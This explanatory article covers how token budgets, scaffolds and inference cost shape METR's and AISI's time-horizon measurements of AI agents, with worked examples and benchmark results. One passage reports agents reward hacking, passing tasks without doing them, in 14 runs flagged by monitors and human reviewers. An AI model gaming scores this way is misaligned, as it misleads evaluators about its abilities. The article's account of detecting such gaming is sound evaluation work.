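# Inference cost and compute budgets in measuring the time horizons of AI agents

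## What is a time horizon, and where does spending enter it?

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an engineer two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of horizons against the models' release dates has become one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress.

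An agent is a language model plus software that lets it run commands, edit files, see the results and continue. The time horizon is appealing because it compares agents of very different ability on one scale, in an everyday unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-2, a model from 2019, at two seconds and o3, from 2025, at about 110 minutes. But these are hours of human work, which describe only the task. Two agents can both have a two-hour horizon even if one uses a hundred times as much computation as the other.

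### How METR computes the horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a program that converts data files from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Making a tool for testing trades on past data run thirty times faster takes eight hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers set each task's length to the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times for successful attempts. They estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no such times.

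The agent then attempts every task several times. Each attempt ends up as a success or a failure. Where a task yields a score instead of a plain pass, a threshold set at roughly human performance divides the two. Finally the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the results:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

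Here *t* is the time the task takes a person. The fit supplies the other two numbers: *h*, which is the 50% time horizon, and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms the formula simplifies to

$$p_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the ratio is 1 and the probability is one half, whatever the value of *β*. An agent with a horizon of two hours and *β* = 1 has a predicted success rate of 80% on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The prediction depends on task length only through its ratio to the horizon, and in this example each fourfold increase in length divides the odds of success by four.

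The same curve gives horizons at other probabilities. The agent in the example has an 80% horizon of half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The example agent's 99% horizon would be a little over a minute. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives no 99% figures, partly because they would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

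The formula rests on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

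### What the hours stand for

A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, measured by how long it takes a person, not to how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one attempt what a programmer would build up by trial and error.

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at around a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts can only help with tasks that the agent sometimes solves, so this variation matters to anyone thinking of paying for them.

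Time horizons measure a task's length by how long it takes skilled professionals with no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The same agent would therefore have a far shorter horizon if maintainers' times were used, and anyone comparing its cost with human wages has to decide whose hours to count.

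METR also requires the parts of a task to depend on one another, as in debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. It would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could work on them at once. The requirement rules out the crudest way to buy a longer horizon, which would be to split many small jobs among many copies.

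### Tokens and the cost of one run

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Processing each token takes computation. Researchers call the computation used to run a trained model "inference compute" to distinguish it from the much larger, one-off computation used to train it. Companies that sell access to models generally charge for inference by the token.

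A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, ending when the agent finishes or is cut off. The run is managed by a scaffold, the software around the model that also gives it tools. The scaffold first shows the model the task. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and a command, and the scaffold executes the command and adds the result to the transcript. The scaffold then passes the whole transcript back to the model for the next step, because the model keeps no memory of its own between steps.

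This loop is why bills usually distinguish three kinds of token. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost the most, because it has to produce them one after another. Input tokens, which it reads, are cheaper. Cached input is cheaper still: it is text from earlier steps for which the provider has stored the intermediate results, so that the model need not process it again from scratch. The cost of a run is the sum of the three counts, each multiplied by its price:

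$$C = P_{\text{in}}N_{\text{in}} + P_{\text{cache}}N_{\text{cache}} + P_{\text{out}}N_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose an agent gets instructions of 2,000 tokens and works for 100 steps. In each step it writes 500 tokens and its tools return 1,500, so the transcript grows by 2,000 tokens. The prices below are invented round numbers.

| Kind of token | Tokens in the run | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
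| New input | 200,000 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Cached input | 9,900,000 | $0.50 | $4.95 |
| Output | 50,000 | $25.00 | $1.25 |
| Total | 10,150,000 | | $7.20 |

The agent wrote 50,000 tokens, half a percent of the total. Almost all the rest came from the model rereading its own transcript, and without the cache discount the run would cost $51.75. An evaluator who caps a run at ten million tokens therefore has to specify which tokens count. This run would reach the cap in its final step if all tokens counted, but would use half a percent of it if only output tokens did.

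An agent's cost grows faster than its number of steps, because each new step rereads everything before it. Running the same agent for 200 steps instead of 100 costs $24.40, more than three times as much. A scaffold can reduce the cost by replacing old parts of the transcript with a summary, but the summary may leave out something the agent needs later. With or without summaries, doubling the length of an agent's work doesn't reliably double its cost, as it would for a person paid a fixed wage.

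To measure one model's time horizon, METR launches six runs of each task, or about 1,000 runs in total. At $7.20 per run, that would cost about $7,200.

### Three limits on the agent

Spending affects the time horizon through the agent's success rates, because the agent succeeds or fails under three limits that the evaluator chooses. The logistic formula itself has no term for money.

A token budget is the maximum number of tokens an agent may use in one run. It is the limit most directly tied to cost, but models do different amounts of work with the same budget, because some write much longer chains of reasoning before each command than others. A clock limit stops the run after a set number of minutes or hours. It restricts slow models the most, and speed depends partly on the provider's hardware and how busy it is, which have little to do with the model's capability.

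METR runs an agent six times on each task to estimate its success rate, and counts each run separately. An evaluator could instead give the agent six tries and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. Without any change to the model, this would raise both the success rate and the spending behind each result.

A run that reaches a limit before the work is finished will normally miss the threshold for success, so it counts as a failure when results are reduced to success or failure. This is reasonable because whoever set the task has paid for work that was not finished. Excluding such runs would also overstate the agent's ability, since long and difficult tasks are the most likely to reach a limit. But counting them as failures mixes cases where the agent could not do the task with cases where it only ran out of budget.

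The effect on the horizon can be sizeable. If a tighter token budget cuts off one in five of the successful runs on two-hour tasks by the earlier agent with a two-hour horizon and *β* = 1, its success rate on those tasks drops from 50% to 40%. A curve of the same steepness through that point crosses 50% at 1 hour and 20 minutes, so the same model's horizon is a third shorter.

A budget limit affects only the runs that reach it, and many runs fail for other reasons. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by two older models. In half of the 32 runs by OpenAI's o1, the agent abandoned the task too early, and in 12 of the 31 by GPT-4, it repeated actions that had already failed. A larger budget would not help an agent that quits early, and an agent that repeats failed actions would mostly use the extra tokens to keep repeating them. How much a larger budget helps therefore depends partly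 on the model. METR checks after the runs whether the model had enough tokens, which is necessary because too small a budget would understate the horizon.

### The current trend

Before METR's latest update, its chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or growing about eightfold per year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 2025 estimate, for models since 2019, was a doubling about every seven months, or a little over threefold growth per year. The update, published in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

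The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single model's estimate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The suite had few tasks that long, and the model solved most of them. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the time people take on the tasks through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another.

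That is reassuring about the slope as far as human times are concerned, because an error that affects all models alike moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. But spending per task could have risen from one model to the next, in which case it would account for part of the slope.

### Three ways to triple a horizon

An agent with a two-hour horizon might cost $10 to run on a two-hour task, and its successor a year later might have a six-hour horizon. Tripling in a year is slightly slower than the 2019–2025 trend and much slower than the current one. The significance of the tripling depends on the successor's cost on a six-hour task. A useful measure is the hourly cost, which is the agent's cost on a task divided by the hours the task takes a person, regardless of how long the agent runs. The first agent's hourly cost is $5.

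| Spending on a task at the horizon | Cost of the six-hour task | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | $10 | $1.67 |
| Triples | $30 | $5.00 |
| Rises tenfold | $100 | $16.67 |

If spending stays flat, the new agent does three times as much work for the same money. That looks like progress, though a fall in token prices could account for some of it, since $10 buys three times as many tokens at a third of the old price. If spending triples, an hour's worth of work costs the same as before. This hardly counts against the agent, because a longer task needs more steps and a person would also charge three times as much for it. If spending rises tenfold, each hour's worth of work costs more than three times as much as before, and the developer or evaluator may have achieved part of the longer horizon by letting the agent spend more.

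Even then it is only a suspicion. With $100 to spend, the old agent might still have fallen far short of six hours, perhaps because it would have made no further progress after the first $12. In that case the new agent can turn the extra $88 into finished work and the old one could not, so it is fair to credit the model with the gain. Or the old agent might have reached five hours with $100, in which case most of the apparent progress could have been had a year earlier by spending more. The measured horizons and costs are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires running the old agent again with the new agent's budget.

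## How much is an agent allowed to spend when its horizon is measured?

METR gives different agents different budgets. In tests that METR (2026) described in a February note, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could use 8 million tokens per run and OpenAI's GPT-5 could use 16 million. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, had 32 million in November 2025. METR wants to know how long a task each agent can complete when it has all the tokens it can make use of, so these budgets are poorly suited to comparing what agents can do for the same money.

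### From a new model to a published horizon

METR starts an evaluation on a small set of practice tasks, which it calls the dev set. Its staff use these tasks to learn how the new model behaves, choose a scaffold for it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then measure the horizon on a separate, larger set, so that they don't tune the agent to the tasks they measure it on.

The choice of scaffold affects how many actions an agent can take within a token budget. METR has mostly used two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of one action after another. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each action, several others propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. Triframe executes only the highest-rated proposal, so most of what the model writes never becomes an action, and the same number of tokens allows fewer actions than under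 ReAct.

METR runs an agent six independent times on each task in the main set, with a token limit and a time limit on each run. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the software often breaks down or a task needs repair, so METR has to restart runs and the evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't publish how long the agents work, because that varies too much with the company hosting the model and the set-up.

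METR then checks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers judged 14 of them to be reward hacking. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the model's horizon from about 3 hours and 50 minutes to 2 hours and 42 minutes.

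That is a large effect for about 4% of the runs. A token limit that cut off 14 legitimate successes on the same tasks would have lowered the horizon just as much, so METR's other check, whether the budget was sufficient, also matters.

### Why the budgets are generous

METR's rule is to set the budget high enough for the agent to reach its plateau, the range of spending over which more spending hardly raises success.

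The reason is how METR uses the horizon. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report assessed whether OpenAI's models might soon speed up AI research more than tenfold, or acquire and defend the resources they need to run independently of people. To answer that, METR extrapolated the measured horizon six months ahead, on deliberately aggressive assumptions, to 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. A tight budget would have lowered both the measured horizon and the forecast, and for a safety evaluator, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. A company trying to automate its own research would also be unlikely to stop an agent to save a few dollars.

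The rule makes an agent's total token use a poor guide to how many tokens it needs to reach its horizon. Suppose an agent makes six runs at a two-hour task with a budget of 10 million tokens per run. Three runs succeed after 1 million tokens each. The other three go wrong early and continue to the limit. The agent has used 33 million tokens, 30 million of them on failures. With a budget of 2 million per run, it would have had the same three successes for 9 million tokens, and the evaluator's bill would have been almost three quarters lower.

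The bill also covers tasks that take a person anywhere from seconds to a working day or more, and any runs METR had to restart. Dividing it by the number of tasks gives an average over this suite. To find the cost of a two-hour horizon, one would need to know how much the agent spent on tasks of about two hours, and how small the budget could have been before its success rate began to fall.

Whether an agent's performance plateaus as its token budget grows depends on its scaffold as well as its model. An agent that quits early will have a flat curve, but the same model might use the extra tokens well in a scaffold that made it check its work. According to the February note, prompts that discourage agents from giving up early might moderately improve performance in Claude Code and Codex, the programming scaffolds made by Anthropic and OpenAI. A flat curve is therefore good evidence that more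 tokens wouldn't help the agent in that scaffold, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't help the same model in another.

### Curves of horizon against spending

To check for a plateau, METR plots the horizon at every token budget up to the one it used. It doesn't need to run the agent again, because it has a record of how many tokens each run had used when it ended. For each smaller budget, METR counts the runs that were still unfinished at that point as failures and recalculates the horizon.

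Suppose four of an agent's six runs at a task succeed, after 1, 3, 4 and 12 million tokens. With a limit of 2 million tokens, only one success counts, so the success rate is one in six. At 5 million it is three in six, and from 12 million onwards it is four in six. Repeating this for every task gives a set of success rates for each limit, and fitting a logistic curve to those rates gives the agent's horizon at that limit.

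The curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed that the agent generally used its tokens productively, but that the gains were modest beyond 5 million tokens per run, less than a sixth of its allowance. METR concluded that the models on the chart were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets.

Some of the curves turn upward again at the very end. METR attributes this to the scaffold, which reminds a model to submit its solution when it has almost run out of tokens. Some models had evidently already produced work good enough to pass but submitted it only after the reminder.

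Such an uptick has two possible explanations. The agent may have finished the work long before and needed a prompt to stop, in which case more tokens would have been wasted. Or it may have submitted in a hurry while still working, in which case a larger budget could have brought more successes. METR's February note treats a sudden rise at the end as a possible sign that the agent had too few tokens. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the curve alone, so someone has to read the transcripts or run the agent again with a larger budget. METR reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, whose curve had not clearly flattened, with four times the tokens, and the estimate barely changed.

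The reminder also points to a weakness in the rest of the curve, because an agent with 32 million tokens has no particular reason to finish within the first 5 million. If 5 million had been the real limit, the reminder would have come just before it, and some of the runs that METR counted as unfinished might have passed. The curve therefore probably understates what the agent could do with a small budget and exaggerates how much the later tokens added. This hardly matters for METR's purpose, which is to see whether the right-hand end is flat, but it is a significant problem for anyone who wants to use the left-hand side to estimate how well an agent would do on a smaller budget.

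METR's curve for GPT-5, from August 2025, is easy to use that way because it shows spending in dollars. The philosopher Toby Ord later used it to estimate what an hour's worth of an agent's work costs. But METR had approximated the prices from those of o1, an older OpenAI model. If such prices are all too high by the same factor, the curve's shape and horizons don't change, but every dollar figure on the horizontal axis is too high by that factor. METR also doubted whether GPT-5 had reached its plateau. If it had not, its published horizon depended partly on the budget.

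Both curves describe models that their makers replaced long ago, so neither shows what agents cost in late 2026. They still show how much one can learn from a single set of runs.

### Comparing two models' horizons

Unequal token budgets do little harm to a comparison of two models' horizons if both agents are on their plateaus. Opus 4.5 with 8 million tokens and GPT-5 with 16 million are each doing about as well as they can. Comparisons of spending are less reliable, because even the token counts mean different things for the two models.

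GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got its record budget because METR reached the model through an interface that could not return several replies to one request. According to METR, this made the scaffold use more tokens per action, presumably because it had to send the transcript again for each additional reply. METR raised the budget to compensate and warned that direct comparisons of token use between models could mislead. A reader who saw only the budgets might think that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needed twice as much computation as GPT-5 for a slightly longer horizon.

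Scaffolds are harder to deal with. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so using either scaffold for both would favour one of the models. METR gives each model a scaffold that suits it, which is sensible for measuring the most each can do. It also means that a difference between two published horizons is a difference between two combinations of model and scaffold.

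In the February note, METR found no statistically significant difference between the horizons of two models in its own general-purpose scaffolds and in the developers' products. Critics had suspected that METR's scaffolds understate horizons. METR recalculated the horizons from many random resamples of the data to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, nearly an even split. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

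For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the gap was much wider. METR estimated its horizon at less than an hour in the Codex scaffold and 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's own, although the two sets of tasks were not quite the same. One likely reason is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs with a short report offering to do more if the user wished, although these runs had no user. The results are a fairly good answer to the critics for these models, but they also show that a poor choice of scaffold can cut a model's horizon by more than half.

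Changes to the test can also shift models relative to each other. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and changed the software that runs them. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, so the ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's fell by 28%. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend. When comparing an estimate from before January 2026 with a later one, it is safer to use the older model's revised figure if there is one.

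Some measurement errors cancel out when models are compared. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's horizon rose by about 28%, to 3 hours and 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between them didn't change. The error from too small a budget usually won't cancel out, because it most reduces the horizons of agents that can still make use of more tokens. If those are the newer agents, as is likely, a fixed budget would make progress look slower than it is.

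### Longer tasks strain the rule

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Kinniment and colleagues extended the range in November by adding much longer tasks, but a budget that was ample for an eight-hour task may be far too small for one that takes a person weeks.

Without summaries, the imaginary agent whose 100-step run cost $7.20 would use about 1 billion tokens over 1,000 steps, which would cost $522 at the same prices. Six runs at each of 50 such tasks would cost about $157,000, compared with $7,200 for the entire evaluation of 1,000 shorter runs. Summaries avoid much of this cost, and many models couldn't fit a transcript that long anyway. But the evaluator still has to pay for tokens beyond the start of the plateau to confirm that it is a plateau.

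On long enough tasks, an evaluator may run out of money while the agent's success rate is still rising with more spending. The result is then a lower bound on what the agent could do, and the measured horizon depends on the evaluator's budget as well as the model.

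## How far does a larger token budget lengthen the measured horizon?

On cybersecurity tasks, raising the token budget twentyfold lengthened the best agents' measured horizon about sevenfold. On two software benchmarks, raising the budget beyond what evaluators already use barely improved agents' scores. The effect of a larger budget depends on how many runs the old budget cut off before they could succeed, and most of those are on the longest tasks.

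### A worked example

An imaginary agent succeeds at a task of *t* human hours with probability 1/(1 + *t*/4), so its 50% horizon is four hours. Each successful run needs one million tokens per human hour.

With a budget of 2 million tokens, the agent succeeds at 67% of two-hour tasks and can't finish any longer ones, so its success rate crosses 50% at two hours instead of four. With a budget of 8 million, it still succeeds at half of the four-hour tasks, so the crossing stays at four hours. At 8 million, the agent loses only its successes on tasks longer than eight hours, more than two-thirds of which it would have failed anyway.

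But evaluators read the horizon off a curve fitted to the results from every task in the suite. The table shows the result for a suite with equal numbers of tasks at eight lengths, doubling from 15 minutes to 32 hours.

| Token budget | Success crosses 50% at | Fitted horizon | Score on all tasks | Score on tasks of up to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 hours | 1.7 hours | 41% | 82% |
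| 8 million | 4 hours | 3.1 hours | 52% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 4 hours | 4.0 hours | 56% | 82% |

With a budget of 8 million tokens, failures on the 16-hour and 32-hour tasks steepen the fitted curve and lower its midpoint to 3.1 hours, more than a fifth below the true horizon. Even a budget twice what a run on a horizon-length task needs can therefore shorten the published horizon.

The 80% horizon is much less sensitive to the budget in this example. Limiting the agent to 2 million tokens lowers the fitted value only from one hour to about 56 minutes, compared with unlimited tokens. A budget that sharply reduces a real agent's 80% horizon must be cutting off tasks that the agent would otherwise complete quite reliably.

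AI agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this in *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. The paper compares human time with the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. The number of tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

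Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These figures rise much faster than the fitted exponent implies. If an hour-long task needs one million tokens, then with an exponent of 1 a task that takes a 40-hour week would need 40 million, rather than billions.

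### Scores on seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of larger budgets. The researchers, most of them at AISI, tested six models from May 2025 to March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They ran all six in the same ReAct scaffold and used summaries to keep long transcripts manageable.

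Two of the study's five main benchmarks test software work: TerminalBench consists of command-line jobs, and SWE-Bench Pro of changes to real software projects. FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has specialist questions from many academic fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations that a model grades against criteria written by doctors. The researchers added existing AISI results for two cyber benchmarks. One is a set of 71 puzzles in which the agent must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a single long attack on a simulated company network. Including these results, the study covers 12 models.

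The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. On the main benchmarks, agents attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, they were told whether an answer was correct, and in the other, only that it had been saved. The researchers calculated scores at smaller budgets from the records of the same runs, as METR does.

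They then compared the score at the full budget with the score at the budget that published evaluations usually allow. The last column below gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, since some budget increases were much larger than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
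| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench is small mostly because the budget grew only from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, less than half a doubling. Per tenfold increase in budget, the agents gained almost as much as on FrontierMath. The starting budget was also generous. TerminalBench limits time instead of tokens, and an agent uses roughly 7.3 million tokens by the longest limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median limit is 15 minutes. From 1 to 10 million tokens, AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. A larger budget helps with software tasks, but much of the benefit comes within budgets that some evaluators already allow.

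Performance on SWE-Bench Pro looks much closer to a real plateau. When McFadyen and colleagues told agents whether their answers were correct, only 0.3% of runs used up the 30-million-token budget. The software stopped another 31% because the agent kept submitting equivalent answers. More tokens would hardly have helped these agents in this scaffold.

The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers used only 12 problems. The 11.7-point gain equals about 1.4 problems, and it varied widely between models. The agents could also submit several answers in one run, which raised scores on all five main benchmarks and probably accounts for part of the gains in the table.

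### Which curves were still rising

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's score as still rising if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rose at a rate of at least one point per tenfold increase in budget. By this fairly lenient standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the cyber puzzles were still improving at 50 million. Their scores at the full budget are therefore lower bounds on what they could score with more tokens.

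On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Results on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro were mixed. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. An agent that gets a clear error message can use its next million tokens to fix the fault, while a model that gives medical advice gets no such message and has little reason to change its answer. This explanation fits most of these results, but it fits SWE-Bench Pro less well, because agents there could run code and still gained very little from the last 14 million tokens.

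### What changes between model generations

McFadyen and colleagues also asked why newer models score higher at large budgets. They separated the improvement into three parts:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which rules out a single lucky success.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve a task within its reach.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed at tasks within its reach.

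A regression for each benchmark estimates how each part changes from the oldest model to the newest, at average task difficulty. The coefficient for reach on the cyber puzzles is 0.488, so the newest model reaches about 49 percentage points more of the puzzles than the oldest. Efficiency is on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so its coefficient of −0.599 means that the newest model needs about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest (10^−0.599 ≈ 0.25). The table converts all the coefficients the same way.

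| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solution | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber puzzles | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |

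The researchers conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. This matches how consistent the changes were, since reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. But cutting output tokens by three quarters in about a year is also a large change, and there is no common unit for comparing it with a 49-point gain in reach.

Newer models could also look less efficient than they are, because they solve harder tasks that need more tokens. When the researchers kept only the tasks that every model had solved, newer models still used fewer output tokens on the same four benchmarks, though the reduction on the cyber puzzles was 60% instead of 75%. These figures exclude the tokens a model reads, which made up nearly all the tokens in the hypothetical 100-step run described earlier, so they don't translate directly into lower bills or more work per million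 tokens of budget.

Newer models also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in budget once they had begun to solve tasks. The rank correlation between release date and the size of the gain (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.94 on the cyber puzzles, 0.60 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, and weak or close to zero on the other three benchmarks.

A single fixed budget can therefore understate progress. Suppose that last year's agent had a horizon of one hour and this year's has four hours, and that both need one million tokens per human hour. With a budget of 2 million tokens, their success rates fall to 50% at one hour and two hours, so the measured horizon only doubles although the actual horizon quadrupled. If the new agent needs only half a million tokens per human hour, the same budget covers four hours of work, and the measured horizon quadruples too. A tight budget understates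 newer models when their horizons grow faster than their token efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models expanded the range of solvable tasks more consistently than they reduced the tokens needed for tasks that models could already solve.

The pattern varies between benchmarks, though. Gains in reach were significantly larger on harder tasks only for the cyber puzzles, TerminalBench and FrontierMath. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a larger budget won't favour the newer model in every comparison.

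### From scores to horizons

McFadyen and colleagues measured scores, not time horizons. A score is an average over whichever tasks a benchmark contains, and they didn't relate those tasks to the time people need for them, so their results can't show how many hours a larger budget adds to the horizon.

The logistic formula can estimate how many hours a larger budget adds to the horizon only if the budget raises the odds of success by the same factor for tasks of every length. In that case, if an agent's success rate at its horizon rose from 50% to 62%, its odds of success would rise from 1 to 1.63, and with *β* = 1 the horizon would be 63% longer. But a token limit leaves short tasks unaffected and turns every success on tasks beyond a certain length into a failure.

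In the worked example, raising the budget from 2 million to 8 million tokens lengthens the fitted horizon from 1.7 to 3.1 hours. The score on all tasks rises by about 10 points, but the score on tasks of up to two hours doesn't change. An evaluator who had only the short tasks would conclude that the extra tokens made no difference.

A larger token budget could therefore lengthen the horizon while adding only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, if few of the benchmark's tasks are long enough to need more than 16 million tokens. AISI cites a test that suggests this, the research organisation Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would take an engineer weeks, and it got further than earlier models could.

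The 12-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is just as hard to convert into a change in time horizon. The models answered exam questions without tools, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can carry out a longer project. Scores and horizons may well rise together, but showing this requires measuring horizons at several token budgets.

### Cyber horizons at different budgets

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives 80% time horizons on the institute's cyber puzzles with a deliberately low budget of 2.5 million tokens per run. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February, AISI had estimated that the best models' horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when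 any one model was left out. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend.

The low budget keeps results comparable over time and also makes the tasks hard enough. AISI says that without it, the models succeeded too often for a horizon to be calculated. A logistic curve can't show where success begins to decline unless the models fail some tasks. METR's July 2026 review of capability metrics lists this as a legitimate reason to fix a budget, because a higher one can bring every model close to the top score and hide the differences between them.

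Even a limit of 2.5 million tokens barely limited the newest models. Only six of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run, and also solved the sixth in every run when AISI removed the limit. Mythos Preview evidently needed less than about a third of a million tokens per hour of human work on these tasks, far below AISI's round figure of millions of tokens for a one-hour task.

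In July, the institute published time horizons measured at several token budgets. At the frontier, the 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Since these are 80% horizons, the smaller budget must have cut off many runs on tasks that the models could do reliably with more tokens.

For models released over the previous year, the trend in the measured time horizon was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days with that budget, compared with every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens. Both trends are much faster than the earlier estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, which covered a longer period that ended before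 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Comparing 4.7 months with 40 days would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the budget.

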